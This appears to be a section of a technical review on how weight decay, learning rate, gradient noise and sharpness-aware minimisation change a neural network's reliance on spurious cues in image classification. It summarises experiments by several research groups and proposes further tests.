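$$\lambda\left(\gamma_c + \frac{\gamma_s}{B}\right).$$

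Minimising the two-margin loss with this penalty gives the cue no weight if $B \le \frac{1}{2p-1}$, however weak the decay is. Refitting the last layer with an L1 penalty has the same threshold. Below it, the core feature completely replaces the cue, as Truong and Truong predict.

Above the threshold, the network can keep using the cue and even use it instead of the core feature. At $B = 2$, the network uses only the cue when $\lambda$ is between 0.3 and 0.8. As weight decay approaches zero, the cue's contribution approaches 0.55, half its value in the linear model.

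Truong and Truong's theory needs a direct comparison of the two norms in a real network. One way would be to train one copy of the network on balanced data and another on data with a high agreement rate, then compare their norms at the same smallest training margin. The copies would have to omit batch normalisation, because it makes the norm a poor measure of the solution.

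## Learning rate, gradient noise and sharpness-aware minimisation

The two-feature model assumes infinitely small steps, so the learning rate $\eta$ affects only how fast training proceeds. Real training takes finite steps computed from random batches, and both the size and the randomness of these steps can change which solution the network reaches.

An optimiser setting can lower a network's final reliance on the cue by keeping $\gamma_s$ small from the start, or by letting it grow and then reducing it. Suppose two networks both end with $\gamma_c = 10$ and $\gamma_s = 1$, but $\gamma_s$ never exceeded 1 in the first and had earlier reached 4 in the second. Their final test results would be the same, so measurements during training are needed to show that only the second network reduced its use of the cue.

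### Accuracy at different learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at a range of learning rates on data with a planted cue. The minority made up 2.5% of the training examples in Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in the parity task, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the ten-class digit-and-photograph images. For fully connected networks on the last two datasets, they raised the minority share to 25%. They trained each network using SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay until it classified every training example correctly. They stopped raising the learning rate when a run diverged or its test accuracy dropped by more than 25%.

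Accuracy on unbiased test data, where the cue carries no information, generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy in each range.

| Data | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
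| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Digit and photograph | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Digit and photograph | fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |

A network that used only colour would score 10% on the unbiased Coloured MNIST test, so even the worst networks had learned much about digits. Assuming the ResNet-18 correctly classified every image with a matching colour, its accuracy on the other images ranged from 65% to 91%. All these networks had fitted every minority training example, so the less accurate ones must have memorised many of them. On Coloured MNIST, the learning rate mattered more for the ResNets than for the fully connected network, perhaps because ResNets can memorise the minority examples more easily.

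The gain was smaller for a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. That experiment used AdamW, so the effect isn't limited to plain SGD.

### When the learning rate has its effect

To see which parts of an image affected the output, Barsbey and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a blank image, moves gradually to the real image $x$, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way:

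$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the output is $\gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s$ and both features are zero in the baseline, the attributions of the cue's pixels sum to exactly $\gamma_s f_s$. Their percentage of the total attribution measures relative, not absolute, reliance on the cue.

On Coloured MNIST, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 focused on the cue early and moved away from it later. This suggests that large steps make a network drop the cue after first using it, but the evidence is imperfect because colour and digit occupy the same pixels in this dataset. In Double MNIST, where the two digits are side by side, the percentage of attribution on the core digit varied with learning rate in the same way as the neurons' selectivity for that digit.

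The high learning rate seems to have its effect early in training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different points. Lowering it after 1,000 steps, or about two epochs, gave almost the full benefit of the high rate. CIFAR-10 has no planted cue, although attribution to the background was lower in networks trained at higher rates.

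They also cut the learning rate tenfold after 1,000 steps on Coloured MNIST, and higher starting rates still gave better results. Networks that started at a higher rate also had a higher rate after the cut, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the early steps. In another run, they kept training until the loss fell below 0.00001, well after the network had fitted every example. The extra training barely changed test accuracy at either low or high learning rates.

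A more direct test of late removal would train a network at a learning rate of 0.001 until it fitted the data, then raise the rate to 0.1 on the same data. In the closest evidence, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a large learning rate, and it stopped responding to the box. But they fine-tuned on images without boxes, so the data had changed too.

### Comparison with other settings

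Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18, and the table gives the highest unbiased accuracy for each. Momentum carries part of the previous steps into the next one, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Adaptive SAM is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | Double MNIST | Digit and photograph |
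|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| Weight decay at a high learning rate | 94.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

Apart from the last row, the lowest accuracies were 68–73% on Coloured MNIST, 85–88% on Double MNIST and 24–26% on the digit-and-photograph images, so several settings helped about as much as the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues' stronger claim is that large learning rates consistently produce networks that are both robust and compressible. A compressible network keeps its accuracy after many of its neurons are removed.

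Some of these settings may work the same way as the learning rate. Momentum of 0.99 makes the effective step about 100 times as long as it is without momentum. Smaller batches make each step noisier. Weight decay can raise the effective learning rate of a network with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-18, so the good results with weight decay here don't show that a smaller weight norm removed the cue.

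### Confident errors on minority examples

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates reduce reliance on the cue by making the network overconfident. Early in training, the network predicts from the cue, so it classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly. Large steps quickly increase the size of the weights and outputs. The loss on a correct prediction then shrinks exponentially, while the loss on a mistake keeps growing in proportion to the output. The minority examples therefore dominate the loss and its gradient, as if they had been upweighted.

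The table uses the two-margin loss to show how this affects each feature. It assumes two classes, $p = 0.975$ and a network that has learned only the cue. A positive pull on a margin means a training step would increase it.

| Cue margin | Minority's share of the loss | Pull on the cue margin | Pull on the core margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.244 | 0.280 |
| 3.66 | 79% | 0 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 99.8% | −0.025 | 0.025 |

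With tiny steps, the cue margin in the two-feature model never exceeds its balance point, which is 3.66 here. A large step can overshoot that point, and the minority examples then push the margin back down.

But overconfidence doesn't strengthen the pull on the core feature. In the table, that pull falls by about half as the cue margin rises from 3.66 to 8. The minority's share of the loss rises mainly because the majority's loss disappears. The mechanism better explains how large steps could reduce the cue's contribution than how they help the network learn the core feature.

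Barsbey and colleagues also prove that, as the outputs grow, the gradient on the part of the network that uses the cue becomes much larger than the gradient on the part that uses the core feature. The proof assumes that the core part has already settled on a stable rule, so that its gradient on minority examples is about zero. It therefore can't explain how the network learns that rule.

Barsbey and colleagues changed the learning rate and measured the effect on accuracy, so their comparison across learning rates is causal evidence. Their main evidence for the mechanism is correlational. The largest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples at any point in training correlated very strongly with final unbiased accuracy, but a higher learning rate could raise both without one causing the other.

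The focal-loss results come closer to testing the mechanism, because focal loss is designed to shift weight towards the network's mistakes. It did almost as well as a high learning rate on Coloured MNIST but helped much less on the digit-and-photograph images. Putting more weight on mistakes therefore seems to help, but it doesn't seem to account for the whole effect of a high learning rate. A better test would cap the minority's share of the loss while keeping the learning rate high.

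Puli and colleagues suggested instead that large steps keep the network away from the max-margin solution, which leaves its margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues checked this by dividing the average majority loss by the average minority loss, so that a ratio of 1 would mean equal losses. On Double MNIST, the ratio was $9.5 \times 10^{-3}$ at a low learning rate and $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at a high one, so the high rate made the losses less equal. On Coloured MNIST, the ratios at the two rates were similar, at $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{-3}$.

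These ratios also give reason to doubt that the cue's absolute contribution fell. In the two-margin loss, the ratio is about $e^{-2\gamma_s}$ when both margins are large and positive. Taken literally, the Double MNIST figures give $\gamma_s \approx 2.3$ at the low learning rate and $5.9$ at the high learning rate. These estimates are rough, because the task has ten classes and a few badly classified images can dominate an average loss.

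### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It first takes a step uphill, to nearby weights where the loss is higher, and computes the gradient there. It then applies this gradient to the original weights:

$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{w}).$$

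Here $\rho$ is the length of the uphill step, and $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary SGD.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also helps a network learn several features at once. They tested this on an artificial task with four input coordinates. Two coordinates gave a point on one half of a straight line, and the other two gave a point on one of two spiral arms. Either feature alone determined the label of every example, so $p = 1$. The network processed the line and the spiral separately, then combined them with last-layer weights $v_e$ for the easy line and $v_h$ for the hard spiral.

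SGD learned to classify the data perfectly but represented the spiral poorly. A simplified form of SAM, which takes the uphill step only in the last layer, learned both features well. Springer and colleagues explain this by splitting each example's gradient for the earlier layers into two factors. Up to sign, it is

$$\sigma\bigl(-y(v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h)\bigr)\,\bigl(v_e\nabla\Phi_e + v_h\nabla\Phi_h\bigr),$$

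where $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$ are the network's outputs for the line and the spiral. The first factor is the example's weight in the update. In the second, $v_e$ and $v_h$ act as separate learning rates for the two features.

The uphill step lowers the weight on whichever feature currently does most to fit the labels. Suppose that $v_e = 2$ and $v_h = 1$, that the line fits the batch five times as well as the spiral, and that $\rho = 1$. The temporary weights are then about 1.02 and 0.80. This has two effects:

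- **Smaller steps for the well-learned feature.** The effective learning rate falls by 49% for the line and by 20% for the spiral.
- **More weight on examples that only the easy feature fits.** With $y\Phi_e = 2$ and $y\Phi_h = -0.5$, an example's weight rises from 0.03 to 0.16. With $y\Phi_e = 0.2$ and $y\Phi_h = 0.5$, it rises only from 0.29 to 0.35.

Springer and colleagues then trained networks with SGD plus an artificial version of each effect. Each effect alone made the spiral easier to decode by a similar amount, and the two together matched the simplified SAM. This is good causal evidence for the artificial task. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM weights examples more evenly, but they couldn't measure separate learning rates for features that share neurons.

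For those datasets, they fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 networks with each method and fitted probes on balanced data. The table gives the probes' error rates, averaged over four runs.

| Dataset | Feature | Role | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | core | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | gender | cue | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | bird | core | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | background | cue | 21.8% | 19.7% |

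Springer and colleagues call whichever feature is harder to decode after SGD the "hard" feature, which in both datasets is the spurious cue. SAM made both the cue and the core feature more decodable, although the difference for the Waterbirds background is about as large as the variation between runs. The improved representation therefore still contains the cue, but it should help last-layer retraining, which needs a well-represented core feature. Springer and colleagues didn't measure how much the original classifiers relied on the cue. In the artificial task, the ratio of the actual last-layer weights barely changed with $\rho$.

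Other work suggests that SAM may only postpone reliance on a strong cue. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied a simple linear network in which each feature's contribution is a product of two trained weights. They trained it on a single example and proved that a feature of strength $\mu$ grows at the rate

$$2\mu\left(1 - \frac{\rho\mu}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ measures the overall size of the weights, and time runs on a rescaled clock. With $\rho = 1$ and $n = 2.5$, a feature of strength 1 grows at a rate of 1.2 and a feature of strength 2 at only 0.8. Once $n$ reaches 6, the rates are 1.7 and 2.7, so the stronger feature grows faster. If the loss goes to zero and the direction of the weights converges, SAM reaches the same max-margin direction as gradient descent. A cue that is stronger than the core feature would then gain influence later in training. But a single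 example can't include exceptions, so the proof doesn't cover a minority that opposes the cue.

In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) argue that SAM strengthens the preference for simple solutions, because it makes solutions that depend on a few individual examples less stable. This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, but in Chang and Khanna's task the label is the product of two bits and all the other bits are irrelevant. A simpler solution to that task is one that ignores the irrelevant bits, whereas Springer and colleagues gave the network two useful features. Chang and Khanna's argument could even favour the core feature, since a network that uses the cue has to memorise the exceptions one by one. They didn't test data with a spurious cue.

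### Whether gradient noise removes cue neurons

SGD computes each step from a random batch, so its gradient is the full gradient plus noise. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can drive a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Once these weights are all zero, their gradient is zero on every batch, so they stay at zero. Near zero, the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, so it multiplies them by a random factor.

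Random multiplication tends to shrink numbers even when it leaves their average unchanged. For example, multiplying a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability keeps its average the same, but one step of each kind leaves only 75% of it. The signal from the data has to be strong enough to overcome this shrinkage. For a single neuron with one input, trained on squared loss with noisy labels, Chen and colleagues proved that zero attracts the weights if

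$$\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise and the activation function has a slope of 1 at zero. The right-hand side is the signal, which measures how well the input predicts the label.

Whether this would remove cue neurons or core neurons depends on what the network has already learned. Chen and colleagues didn't study that, but we can extend their condition by replacing the label with the part of it that the rest of the network doesn't yet predict. Let the core feature and the cue both be $+1$ or $-1$.

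| $p$ | Cue signal, nothing learned | Core signal, cue learned | Cue signal, core learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and the noise term $\eta\zeta^2/2$ is 0.5. If the network learns the cue first, the noise removes small core neurons before they can grow. If it learns the core feature first, the noise removes small cue neurons. At $p = 0.6$, the same noise would remove small cue neurons from the start. So noise could preserve reliance on a strong cue or help eliminate it, depending on the order of learning. The condition covers only neurons with weights already close to zero, so a large cue neuron would have to shrink for some other reason before the noise could remove it.

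The timing of the noise also matters. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) point out in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that the strength of ordinary SGD noise depends on the training loss, so the noise fades as the network fits its data. Large steps can keep the loss high for a long time, because the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. The noise then continues to shrink weights that the network doesn't need.

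In simple linear networks like those Moon and colleagues studied, this process leads to the solution with the fewest active features, under some conditions on the data. If the core feature is perfectly predictive and equally strong in every example, that solution uses it alone, because a network that relied on the cue would need extra features to memorise the examples where the cue is wrong. The max-margin solution can favour the cue on the same data, as it did in Puli and colleagues' noisy linear task. Large steps could therefore lead a network to replace the cue with the core feature in cases where small steps would leave it relying on the cue. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured a similar effect in deeper networks and found sparser features in their experiments, but they didn't test whether the networks stopped relying on a spurious cue.

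Chen and colleagues also found signs of collapse in image networks. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, partly because groups of neurons became nearly identical. When they kept the rate high for longer, even after test accuracy had levelled off, fewer neurons remained independent, and accuracy was higher once they lowered the rate. The effect of batch size was less regular, whereas under a simple noise account smaller batches would always cause more collapse.

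Barsbey and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. As the learning rate increased, accuracy on unbiased data improved before the activations became sparser. They conclude that large learning rates cause sparse activations, but that this sparsity is not the reason for the better accuracy. Colour-selective neurons in their networks also often became selective for digits instead, whereas collapse would have left them inactive or made them copies of other neurons.

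Different kinds of noise may have different effects. Chang and Khanna found that adding equal random noise in every direction doesn't change which solutions are stable, though it speeds up escape from unstable ones. This noise doesn't fade as a neuron's weights approach zero, and in Chen and colleagues' theory it is that fading that traps neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network learns the cue first even with batch noise.

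The parity task would allow a direct test, because the input weights show which neurons respond to the cue. Researchers could train networks to the same core accuracy at a fixed learning rate, then vary only the batch size and count how many cue neurons and how many other neurons shrink to zero.
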